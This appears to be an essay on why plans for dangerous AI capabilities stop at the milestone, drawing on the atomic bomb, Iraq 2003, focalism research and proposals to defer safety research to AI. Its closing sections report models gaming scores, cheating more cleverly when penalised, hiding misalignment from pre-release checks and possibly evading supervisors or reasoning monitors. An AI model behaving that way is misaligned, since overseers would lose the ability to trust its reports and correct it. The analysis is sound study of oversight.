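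The result also came only four months after a narrower one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature method, and found a new attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. Two results are too few to forecast when a model will find a practical attack, but replacing encryption takes so long that waiting for a clearer trend would be risky.

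### When attackers are faster than defenders

Biology may be the hardest case for the adaptation buffer, because there is no way to protect people as quickly as a software company can send one repair to a billion devices. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, yet much of the world waited longer for doses.

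Work on a vaccine against a new pathogen also cannot begin until somebody has identified the pathogen. If an attacker releases the pathogen on the day the capability becomes widely available, vaccine work starts no earlier than L. If it starts at L, then A = L and the formula gives E = R, so the exposed period lasts as long as it takes to develop and distribute the vaccine. A longer lag would postpone the attack but would not shorten the exposure that follows.

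General defences can start sooner because they don't depend on the particular pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and hospitals can watch for unusual infections. Screening might take months to introduce if a government required it, while installing equipment to clean the air in public buildings would probably take years. A plan therefore needs a separate R for each defence and should not assume that the quickest defence is enough.

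If the necessary defences would take ten years and open-weight models follow within one, adaptation alone leaves society exposed for at least nine years. Developers and governments would then have to lengthen the lag, L, by protecting the weights and not publishing them. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to such controls, and this combined approach fits biology better than Toner's title suggests.

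Practical obstacles to a biological attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, may still give defenders more time than you would expect from benchmark scores. Nobody knows how long those obstacles will last as models improve, so it would be unwise to rely on them for the ten years in this example.

### Does slow adoption give society more time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the arrival of a very capable system is the right event to plan around. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no single level of general ability would suddenly change AI's effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which were unmistakable and changed the world at once. If a company announced AGI, businesses and governments would not immediately know what to do differently.

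In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because they depend on slow work outside the laboratory. Businesses have to build products from the models, learn where they fail, reorganise jobs and satisfy regulators. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have time to watch how AI changes work and respond as they learn, and a crash programme based on the date of AGI would be a mistake.

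Misuse can happen before a model is widely adopted, because one attacker with one copy is enough. The attacker needs a specific ability, not a general one, which is a reason to plan around narrower thresholds rather than AGI. One such threshold is the ability to find and exploit software flaws. If tests show that a model has this ability, software makers know to prepare for many more repairs.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against misuse lie outside the model, just as email filters stop more fraudulent messages than attempts to make writing tools refuse to produce them. Defenders can use AI too, and often have more money and better access than criminals. Toner's position is similar, and the work on Firefox supports this view.

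But their evidence for slow adoption applies to defenders as well. A power company that takes years to adopt a useful new tool will probably also take years to adopt a new defence, as the 18% figure for servers suggests. A small group of attackers, however, can change its methods in a week. Slow adoption therefore makes R longer and leaves L roughly unchanged, so the more confident a government is that adoption will be slow, the earlier it should start on the defences.

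## Why do plans tend to stop at the milestone?

Some defences take so long to build that work on them has to begin before anyone has the dangerous capability, but developers' plans rarely require anyone to start this work. Many planners have written about what comes after the milestone, including some who planned the atomic bomb and the invasion of Iraq, although a common complaint is that planners think only about the milestone itself.

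### Is the claim true?

Whether plans stop at the milestone depends on what counts as a plan. AI companies' frameworks commit them to little beyond handling their own models, and no company scored above a D for long-term safety in the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. But OpenAI recommended defences against biological attack in a June 2025 warning, and Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview.

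Governments plan more thoroughly for some problems than for others. Britain's risk register assigns no department to an AI accident, but Britain and the United States have set deadlines running to 2035 for moving to new encryption methods. Those methods already exist, so officials have definite work to schedule.

Ordinary organisations may plan less than either. In 2024 Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that very few of the organisations he knew took continued AI progress seriously in their strategies, even though many looked ten or more years ahead and prepared for recessions and natural disasters. He based this on many conversations rather than a survey, and attitudes may have changed since.

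Money, staff and authority tend to run out at the milestone, even when a plan sensibly covers what follows.

### Why an organisation might stop there

Milestones are easier to measure than what follows them. OpenAI could test whether Astra was able to take over a computer through a well-protected browser, but no single test can show whether society is ready for a model that does so. People can still measure parts of the later period. Cloudflare knows what share of website servers support the new encryption, and software makers could report how many known flaws they haven't fixed. A first draft would be vague about this period because it is hard to measure, but that doesn't explain why later drafts stay vague.

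Companies also have an incentive to arrive first, because the leader wins customers and investors. A year spent helping hospitals repair their software would benefit rivals' customers as much as the company's own. Helen Toner, who described the adaptation buffer, told TIME in 2025 that AI teams, which she did not name, had repeatedly had to skip steps to beat a competitor to launch. If competition can lead companies to skip checks on their own products, it probably discourages work that mainly helps outsiders even more. But competition cannot explain the gap in Britain's risk register, since the officials who write it have no competitors.

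Often nobody is responsible for the period after the milestone. A developer can restrict its model and decide when to release it, but it depends on software makers to write repairs and on organizations such as hospitals to install them. All three could do their own jobs well without anyone checking whether the repairs will be in place by the release date.

Plans also tend to stop at the milestone because uncertainty grows the further ahead they look. Suppose a plan has to allow for whether a rival catches up within six months, whether thieves take the weights, and whether the government intervenes. These three yes-or-no questions produce eight possible situations, and three more about the following year raise the number to 64. Nobody can write a full plan for each, but some preparations are useful in most of them. For example, offline copies of patient records help a hospital after an attack,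 whether the attacker used a stolen model or an open-weight one. Uncertainty therefore justifies planning the later period in less detail, but not leaving it out.

Mollick describes how extreme forecasts can discourage planning. People who expect a superintelligence to save or doom everyone think preparing would be useless, and people who dismiss such forecasts as marketing see no need to prepare. Both groups then neglect the effects of systems that already exist.

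Finally, planners may leave out the aftermath on purpose, betting that later officials, or AI systems themselves, will be able to deal with it. Few plans state this bet openly.

### When stopping there is reasonable

Planning past the milestone takes time and money, the milestone may never come, and people who wait will know more. A detailed plan can also commit people to the wrong response, which was one reason Anthropic gave up its early lists of safeguards.

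If defenders begin on the day the capability first exists (A = 0), the formula for the exposed period implies that society is exposed only if the work takes longer than the diffusion lag (R > L). If the lag is four months, a browser maker that can write a repair and get it to most users within a month may safely wait until the capability exists, but a government agency that needs 54 months to replace its encryption cannot. An organisation could therefore sort its preparations by how long they take and begin now only with those that would take longer than the lag.

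Estimates of the lag vary, so a five-month job might be finished two months early or two months late. A cautious planner would use the shorter estimate. Waiting is also safe only if someone already has the authority, staff and access to start promptly. Putting off the work is never safe when it concerns a step that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

### What the psychological experiments found

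People who imagine a future event tend to forget how much else will be going on at the time. Psychologists call this *focalism*. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) studied it in *Focalism*, mainly with American students who followed college football. In their first experiment, one or two months before a game, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win and after a loss. About half first filled in a "diary" for an ordinary day soon after the game, estimating how long they would spend in class, with friends, at meals and so on. Those fans predicted that the result would affect their happiness over the following three days less than the other fans did.

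They were probably right. In a second study, 263 fans rated their happiness early each week for up to five weeks, and the result of Saturday's game made no reliable difference to their ratings. When the researchers asked some of them what they had been thinking about that day, only three of 283 answers mentioned the game.

A third study compared predictions with outcomes for the same people, but it had only 27 participants, who rated their happiness on a nine-point scale. Fans who had not completed the diary expected a win to raise their happiness by 1.43 points the next day. After their team won, they were 0.14 points below their usual level. Fans who had completed the diary expected a rise of 0.08 points and reported a fall of 0.54. The average error was 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. The standard test for a difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.10),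 though a test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted was.

In the last experiment, run in 1999, 62 students imagined that a new Gulf war had ended with the overthrow of Saddam Hussein and the installation of a democratic, pro-American government. Students who had not completed a diary expected the news to raise their happiness by an average of 2.16 points, compared with 1.08 for those who had. The students were predicting their own feelings, so the result does not show that they misjudged what would happen in Iraq.

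Wilson and colleagues caution that the diary reduced the error without removing it, and might not work for major events such as winning the lottery. They suspect that focalism is worse for the distant future but did not test this. They cite an experiment by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope in which people considered how busy they would be when planning the next week, but did so much less when planning a week a year away. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) still lists overestimating how long feelings last as a known error in predicting emotions.

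The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross demonstrated it in 1994. In one of their studies, students expected on average to finish their theses in about 34 days and took more than 55. According to Wilson and colleagues, Buehler's group identified two causes: people focus on the task ahead instead of remembering how long similar ones took, and they think wishfully about obstacles.

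This error leads people to underestimate how long it takes to prepare for the aftermath, though it doesn't make them ignore the aftermath. In the earlier software example, if repairs took nine months instead of six, the exposed period would double.

Goals can narrow attention too. According to *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), hundreds of experiments have found that specific, difficult goals improve performance, but people may neglect whatever the goal leaves out. The paper cites an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger in which students proofread a paragraph containing grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students told specifically to correct one kind. The paper doesn't give the size of this effect.

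They also argue that people tend to relax once they reach a goal. In a study of New York taxi drivers, many stopped work when they had earned a set amount for the day. On rainy days they earned it sooner and went home early, just when more people wanted a taxi. A team that has spent years working towards a milestone might similarly slacken after reaching it, even though the aftermath is only beginning.

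Researchers dispute how serious these side effects are. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, two leading researchers on goals, criticised the article. Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that goals can have both benefits and systematic harms, and called for more research on the full range of effects.

### From individuals to organisations

An organisation can assign one person to reach the milestone and another to think about what follows, whereas a student predicting his mood has nobody to remind him of the rest of his week. Focalism in most of the organisation's staff would then matter little, but it could still matter in the few people who make the final decision, particularly if they do not consult the others.

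The research on goals applies more directly, because organisations set goals for their staff and reward those who meet them. In the late 1960s, Ford's Lee Iacocca wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and went on sale in 1970. Ordóñez and colleagues report that managers approved safety checks that nobody had carried out. The resulting car, the Pinto, had a fuel tank that could catch fire in a collision, and 53 people died in such fires.

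The Pinto is a single case, and Ordóñez and colleagues chose it because it went badly. They also cite a comparison of many companies, which found that those issuing frequent quarterly earnings reports were more likely to meet analysts' expectations but invested less in research. Short-term targets may lead companies to neglect long-term work, but companies with less need for research may also report more often. None of these studies measured how well an organisation had planned for the period after a milestone, so real projects provide a more direct, though less controlled, test.

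### The atomic bomb

In June 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant sent President Roosevelt a plan for building an atomic bomb. It covered the factories and the organisation of the work in detail, but included almost nothing about what the weapon would be for. Bush and Conant expected a bomb by early 1944, but the first test took place in July 1945, so the planning fallacy affected even this unusually well-funded project.

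The doubtful assumption was that America and Britain could use secrecy to keep the bomb to themselves for a long time. In September 1944, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, met at Hyde Park in New York State and rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project and seek an agreement on controlling it. The text they agreed, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), required "the utmost secrecy". It also provided for the two governments to keep working together after Japan's defeat, and for enquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr, who had argued for openness. The leaders therefore had a plan for the aftermath, but it depended on no one else building a bomb soon.

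Bush and Conant disagreed and put their reasons in writing the same month. They told Stimson that the Soviet Union could have a bomb within three or four years, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation with access to laboratories, factories and military sites in every country. *Biological warfare* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, says that Bush also worked openly on rules for biological weapons as a trial run for the rules he would recommend for the bomb.

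The memorandum arrived too late to influence the two leaders. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant approached Stimson on 19 September, about the time of the Hyde Park agreement, and Bush learned of the agreement only when Roosevelt called him in several days later. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush records telling the president that science would advance rapidly worldwide after the war, and that he and Conant had just given Stimson their thoughts on control. He was still upset on 25 September, when he complained in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated without his American advisers and had thought the matter "only part way through".

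Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory also wrote about the aftermath. A committee under Zay Jeffries recommended international control in November 1944. In June 1945, another under James Franck argued that America could not rely on secrecy for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an agreement harder to reach. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. But ten days earlier, the government's advisory committee on the bomb had recommended using it against Japan without warning.

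The Chicago scientists had little influence over policymakers. In February 1944, in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Leo Szilard, one of the Franck report's signatories, had complained that administrators' attitude towards scientists had crippled the work. But lack of influence cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the most important doubters were senior. On 25 April 1945, in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that no other country could reach America's position for some years, but that America would almost certainly not be alone in that position indefinitely.

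Officials disagreed about how long that would be. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, is usually credited with the longest estimate, about 20 years. According to a 1945 document published by the State Department, the scientists, industrialists and Army officers closest to the work had told Stimson that Russia could build a bomb without American help in four to 20 years. That range gave support both to officials who wanted an urgent agreement and to those who preferred to wait.

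The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. Bush and Conant had expected it to come one or two years sooner than it did, but an estimate of 20 years would have been off by about 16.

Planning continued after the war ended but settled little. Stimson warned Truman in a memorandum that leaving the Russians out would probably start a secret arms race, and called America's lead a "momentary superiority". The new secretary of state, James Byrnes, wanted to delay. According to OSTI, Bush described policy on the bomb in the autumn as "in a thoroughly chaotic condition". On 3 November, a week before talks with the British and Canadian prime ministers were due to open, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper. Even Groves was now working on the aftermath, and in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*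 he and Bush offered a tentative answer to what America should do with its bombs while it negotiated.

Accepting Bush and Conant's proposal earlier might not have prevented an arms race. The Soviet Union had known about the project since 1942, and the two sides failed to agree on international control when they negotiated in 1946. But an earlier decision would have given the United States more time to negotiate before it used the bomb, because Bush and Conant's warning had reached Roosevelt's government ten months before the first test.

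### Iraq, 2003

Planning for the invasion of Iraq began in November 2001, 16 months before the war. The military plan had four phases, with combat in Phase III and everything after it in Phase IV. In *After Saddam* (2008), Nora Bensahel and six other analysts at RAND examined why the United States was so unprepared for Phase IV. The US Army paid for the study, so there is reason to be cautious where it blames civilians, but the study also criticises General Tommy Franks, the Army officer who commanded the invasion.

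Senior officials assumed that Iraq's ministries would keep working. They planned to replace the people at the top and leave the civil servants to run the country, with help from teams of American advisers. They also expected the police and regular army to maintain order. On that basis, they hoped to reduce the American force to 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers by autumn 2003.

The belief extended beyond the war's supporters at the Pentagon. Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's head of policy, cites a January 2003 paper by the US National Intelligence Council in the notes to Chapter 12 of his book *War and Decision*. The paper described Iraq's local police and regular army as less tainted by Saddam's rule than other agencies and able to help with law enforcement. Feith had an interest in showing that others had made the same mistake, but the passage shows that intelligence analysts saw a role for those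 forces.

Instead, most Iraqi officials left their offices, and looters stripped most public buildings bare. Large numbers of Iraqi soldiers and much of the police deserted, according to a later RAND study. American forces stood aside because they had no instructions to restore order and perhaps too few soldiers to do it. An insurgency soon took hold, and the United States kept more than 100,000 troops in the country.

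Several people had disputed parts of the plan beforehand:

- *Police:* The United States Institute of Peace warned, while officials were still planning the occupation, that American soldiers lacked the training and equipment for law enforcement and that the country had no national police force to send.
- *Troops:* General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee in February 2003 that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, told another committee that he found it hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order than to win the war.
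- *Government:* The State Department's Future of Iraq project had raised many of the right questions about life after Saddam, although RAND doubts that it amounted to a workable plan.

These warnings contradicted different assumptions. Shinseki's estimate concerned the number of soldiers, and someone could have accepted it while still expecting the ministries to function. But any of the warnings could have led officials to also prepare for the possibility that the police would disappear.

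RAND attributes the failure to prepare for the aftermath of the Iraq invasion partly to the argument over whether to go to war. Supporters of the war tended to say that rebuilding Iraq would be manageable, and opponents tended to disagree. Once the government had decided to invade, officials may have taken doubts about the aftermath as attempts to obstruct the decision. The quick replacement of the Taliban government in Afghanistan had also made them optimistic. Congress and the press asked fewer questions than they might have before the September 2001 attacks.

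The people in charge of Phase IV had too little authority. In December 2002, observers at a military exercise noticed that the war plans said little about the postwar period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a new task force to plan it, but the officers planning the invasion outranked the task force's director, and the group had dissolved by the end of March. In January the Pentagon received responsibility for postwar Iraq and set up a civilian office under Jay Garner, a retired general. The office had eight weeks before the war and saw the military plans only shortly before it began.

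Garner's office met other agencies for two days in February to review its plans. They asked who would keep order but did not answer the question. The National Security Council, which should have settled such questions between departments, issued its guidance after the invasion had started. The Pentagon ignored most of the State Department's work and kept the project's leader, Tom Warrick, from joining Garner.

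Franks wanted officials in Washington to handle the aftermath while he fought the war. His civilian superiors expected the Iraqis to keep order, so each relied on others who were unable or unwilling to do the job.

Officials did plan in detail for one part of the aftermath, humanitarian aid. They worked with aid organisations on several scenarios for refugees, hunger and disease, and prepared for more than a million people to leave their homes. The emergency never came, partly because the fighting was quick and left food supplies largely intact. Officials did not consider a similar range of scenarios for public order, where they settled on one.

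RAND thinks the main assumptions were "not unreasonable" when officials made them. The mistake was failing to prepare for alternatives. *Mission Not Accomplished* (Bensahel, 2006) likewise blames optimistic assumptions, poor coordination and a lack of contingency plans. Bensahel also led the later RAND study, so her article is not independent confirmation. RAND claims only that better planning would probably have made the situation more manageable, not that it would have brought peace.

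### How well the explanations fit

| Explanation | Atomic bomb | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| The aftermath is hard to measure | Weak: experts could estimate when a rival would catch up | Partial: officials could not inspect the ministries before the war |
| Rewards go to whoever arrives first | Partial: fear of a German bomb drove the early work | Weak: no rival was trying to invade first |
| Nobody owns the later period | Strong: Truman approved a committee ten weeks before the test | Strong: Garner's office began eight weeks before the war |
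| Uncertainty grows with distance | Partial: estimates ran from four to 20 years | Weak: officials chose one future instead of giving up on prediction |
| Others will cope | Weak: the leaders relied on secrecy | Strong: commanders relied on civilians, and civilians on Iraqis |
| A specific goal narrows attention | Partial: the 1942 plan was almost entirely about building the bomb | Strong: Franks concentrated on winning the war |

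The explanation that fits both cases best is that nobody was responsible for the aftermath until late. In each, the government worked towards the milestone for more than a year before it put any group in charge of what came next, and that group had less than three months before the milestone. By the time the groups were appointed, Roosevelt had already made his agreement with Churchill and Franks had planned his campaign.

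But naming an owner earlier would not have been enough, because the assumptions also supported decisions that leaders wanted to make, and disputing an assumption meant disputing the decision. Anyone who said that the American nuclear monopoly would be short was arguing for telling the Soviet Union about a secret weapon during a war. The invasion of Iraq looked far more expensive if someone said it would need several hundred thousand soldiers. An employee at an AI company who doubted that software makers could repair flaws in time would be in a similar position, because she would in effect be asking to delay a release.

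Bush, Conant, Stimson and Shinseki could all picture the later period, so focalism cannot have been universal. It might have affected Roosevelt or Franks, but political and military reasons explain their choices at least as well. Asking leaders to imagine an ordinary day after the milestone, as the football fans did, might improve their forecasts, but it would not give the people with doubts the rank or the time to change the plan.

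### The trouble with choosing failures

Both cases are famous because something went wrong afterwards, which makes them poor evidence about how often milestone-centred planning fails. Other projects may have stopped planning at the milestone and come to no harm because people improvised well, but historians are less likely to write about those. Two failures also don't show that neglecting to plan for the aftermath caused the outcome, since careful planners can also fail.

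Dissenters benefit from the same selection. People remember Shinseki's estimate because events seemed to confirm it, and forget warnings that proved wrong. Szilard wrote in February 1944 that America had presumably lost its early lead in atomic knowledge, yet America built the first bomb. The experts who expected a million displaced Iraqis were also mistaken. A leader who acted on every serious warning would waste much effort, so ignoring a warning that proved right was not necessarily foolish.

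Hindsight makes this harder to judge. Sanna (2004) describes how people who know how an event turned out come to believe they "knew all along" what would happen. To someone who knows that the Iraqi police deserted, the assumption that they would stay will seem more careless than it did in 2002.

Comparing how different assumptions turned out within one project avoids some of these problems. For Iraq, the same government planned for several possible humanitarian outcomes but only one outcome for public order. The humanitarian plans proved largely unnecessary, so some work was wasted, but the lack of an alternative plan for public order left soldiers without instructions when the looting began. A better test would be to select many projects before anyone knew how they would end, record who was responsible for the aftermath of each, and then see which ones ran into trouble.

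## Can the aftermath be left to AI systems or to later decision-makers?

For some problems, the bet that later officials or AI systems will deal with the aftermath is a good one.

### The case for waiting

Later planners will know more than today's and have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of drug discovery. If AI soon speeds it up dramatically, the work of a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today matters only until then, because AI systems will quickly surpass everything she has found.

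Later voters also have a claim to decide how they live with the technology. A detailed plan made by people who had never seen it could restrict those voters' choices.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, but oppose, an argument for leaving everything until later except *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If a superintelligent system is badly misaligned, the argument goes, it will take over and no other plan will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems.

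The argument for leaving the aftermath to AI doesn't account for the years between now and superintelligence, when AI may be powerful enough to cause serious problems but not wise enough to solve them. It also doesn't address whose goals the system pursues. A system that faithfully obeys a would-be dictator is aligned with him, but nobody else will be able to ask it for help.

### Where waiting fails

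MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do researchers' work to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but people would not think, negotiate or hold elections ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Later planners might therefore know more than today's but have far less time to act on what they know.

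Waiting would do less harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's economic effects will take decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the rapid change may never come, but they argue that much of the preparation requires few resources, so little is lost if it turns out to be unnecessary. They also give several reasons why some of it cannot wait.

*Some problems arise early.* A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or an AI company. This would probably be possible before an AI system could seize power on its own, because the group would already have money, allies and legal authority. If the group succeeded, it would also control later, more capable systems, so nobody else could use them to undo the seizure.

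AI companies currently depend on the researchers who build their models, so researchers could change what companies do if enough of them refused to work for any company that crossed an agreed line. Once AI can do the researchers' jobs, threatening to leave will have little effect.

*Early decisions set precedents.* Governments are already forming rules on autonomous weapons, which could affect the size of their drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, though they base this mostly on private correspondence with senior international officials. The last significant space agreement has lasted almost 60 years with few changes, so a decision about who may mine an asteroid could shape much larger claims later.

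Precedents can last, which is also a reason for caution, because a bad early rule may last as long as a good one. One way to reduce this risk is to make early rules temporary or conditional. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on claiming resources in space could take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

*Some preparations are slow no matter what tools people have.* Political terms last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. Voters and shareholders who want responsible people in charge when very capable AI arrives have to choose them beforehand. Treaties and new institutions also take years, and better AI would not necessarily speed up negotiations between governments that distrust each other.

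*People are more impartial before they know who will win.* Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, one with an 80% chance of winning and the other with 20%. The winner would control everything, but the countries could agree beforehand to split control 80–20 instead. Suppose each country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so each additional share is worth less than the last.

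| | Value of racing | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Country with an 80% chance | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| Country with a 20% chance | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |

Both countries do better by agreeing to share. But once the stronger country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and honouring the agreement only 0.89. The countries should therefore make the agreement before the race ends, and it will hold only if they have also found a way to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard. They think AI might help, which leaves part of their own solution for later.

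Even officials who plan to rely on AI advice have to prepare. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing in 2025, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best available models. If changing purchasing rules and training staff takes two years, a government that waits until the crisis begins will go through it without the advice it expected.

The case for waiting still holds for tasks that come late, don't require rivals to agree, and go faster with better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse place most nanotechnology work in this group, although they would still like a few people to become experts in it.

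### Using AI to make its successors safe

Some AI researchers would leave only the safety research for the next generation of models to AI. In 2023 OpenAI proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it with vast amounts of computing power. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, has more recently argued that if developers are really confident in the models they already have, they can use a model slightly short of superintelligence to work out how to align a superintelligent one.

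The developer would train a model that can do useful research but that people can still supervise. The model would look for ways to make a more capable successor safe, and staff would check its findings. The developer would then use those methods to train the successor, which would do the same work for the next generation, and so on.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* distinguishes partial from full deference. Under partial deference, people rely on AI for some tasks that are hard to check, but do other work themselves or keep controls in place in case the AI cannot be trusted. Under full deference, they rely on its judgement for nearly everything. Redwood Research expects partial deference to matter well before full deference does, so a company could adopt the plan of deferring to AI one task at a time, without announcing it.

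For the plan to work, several things have to be true:

- *Models become useful before they become uncontrollable.* If the first model good enough to do the research can also evade its supervisors, there is no safe period in which to use it.
- *The developer has time.* A company three months ahead of a careless rival may not be able to spend six months on safety research.
- *The developer uses the models for safety.* A model that can study how to make its successor safe can probably also help make it more powerful, which is what a company in a race is tempted to do.
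- *People can trust and check the research.* If they cannot, having more of it is no help.

The plan could end in several ways. People might continue to understand and check the work of each new generation of models. They might gather enough evidence to justify deferring fully to the models, and stop checking. Or the checks might fail, and the developer would have to stop development. Stopping is safe only if rivals also stop or are far behind, so even this narrower plan requires somebody to make arrangements in advance.

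Small weaknesses in the checks would add up. If they miss a serious flaw in one generation out of 20, the chance of missing at least one over five generations is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true figure might be higher, because this calculation treats the generations as independent, while a flawed model would help to train and check the next one.

### AI research that a test can score

AI agents already do some safety research well when a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

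Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests whose questions the agent had never seen. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

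If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 30 of the 40 percentage points between the model's original score and 100%, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

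For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents did not know about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

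That comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat it as a direct contest. Even so, an expert costs $150 an hour and an agent $4, which supports the case for waiting, at least for this kind of work.

The experiment did not test whether people can trust AI research when there is no reliable score. Chen and colleagues chose known faults partly to avoid that problem, since corrections could be checked with a test instead of a fallible person's judgment. The choice of tests still mattered a great deal, because when agents tried to improve on only one test, their methods did not work more generally. The program that checked the agents' code for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared their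 blind spots.

### AI research that needs judgement

A month earlier, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had tried a task closer to ordinary research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when data has changed so much that a model built for tabular data may no longer be reliable.

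For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for experiments and full web access. It could not look up the answer because the human papers were not yet public. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's write-up as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. Both agents proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

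The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human authors later raised. In dozens of rounds, they never recommended accepting a paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers' criticism is mildly encouraging for the plan, because it suggests that AI can sometimes recognise poor research before it can do good research.

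Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the quality was too low for this to matter, and they released material so that others could judge. Newer models may already do better. The study also cannot show whether people would notice that a paper was wrong if it looked good, since neither paper did.

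That is the harder test, and people are unreliable at it even when they judge human work. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The two experiments are compatible, because agents did well when people had already defined the problem and built the tests, and badly when the agents had to judge what would count as an answer. The plan eventually requires agents to make that judgment, because nobody can build a test today that proves a safety method will work on a model far more capable than any that exists.

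### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Both experiments mainly tested whether the agents were competent, but a competent agent might still mislead the people who check its work. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* introduces Christiano (2026) and summarises his view that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Christiano, who was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency until this year, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

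Developers have already missed bad behaviour in their own models. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says it is still difficult to find a model's most worrying behaviour before release. A company that cannot reliably detect misalignment in a model should be cautious about letting that model judge whether the next one is aligned.

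Checking may also become harder as models improve. Researchers can currently read much of the reasoning a model writes out while solving a problem. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that reading this reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

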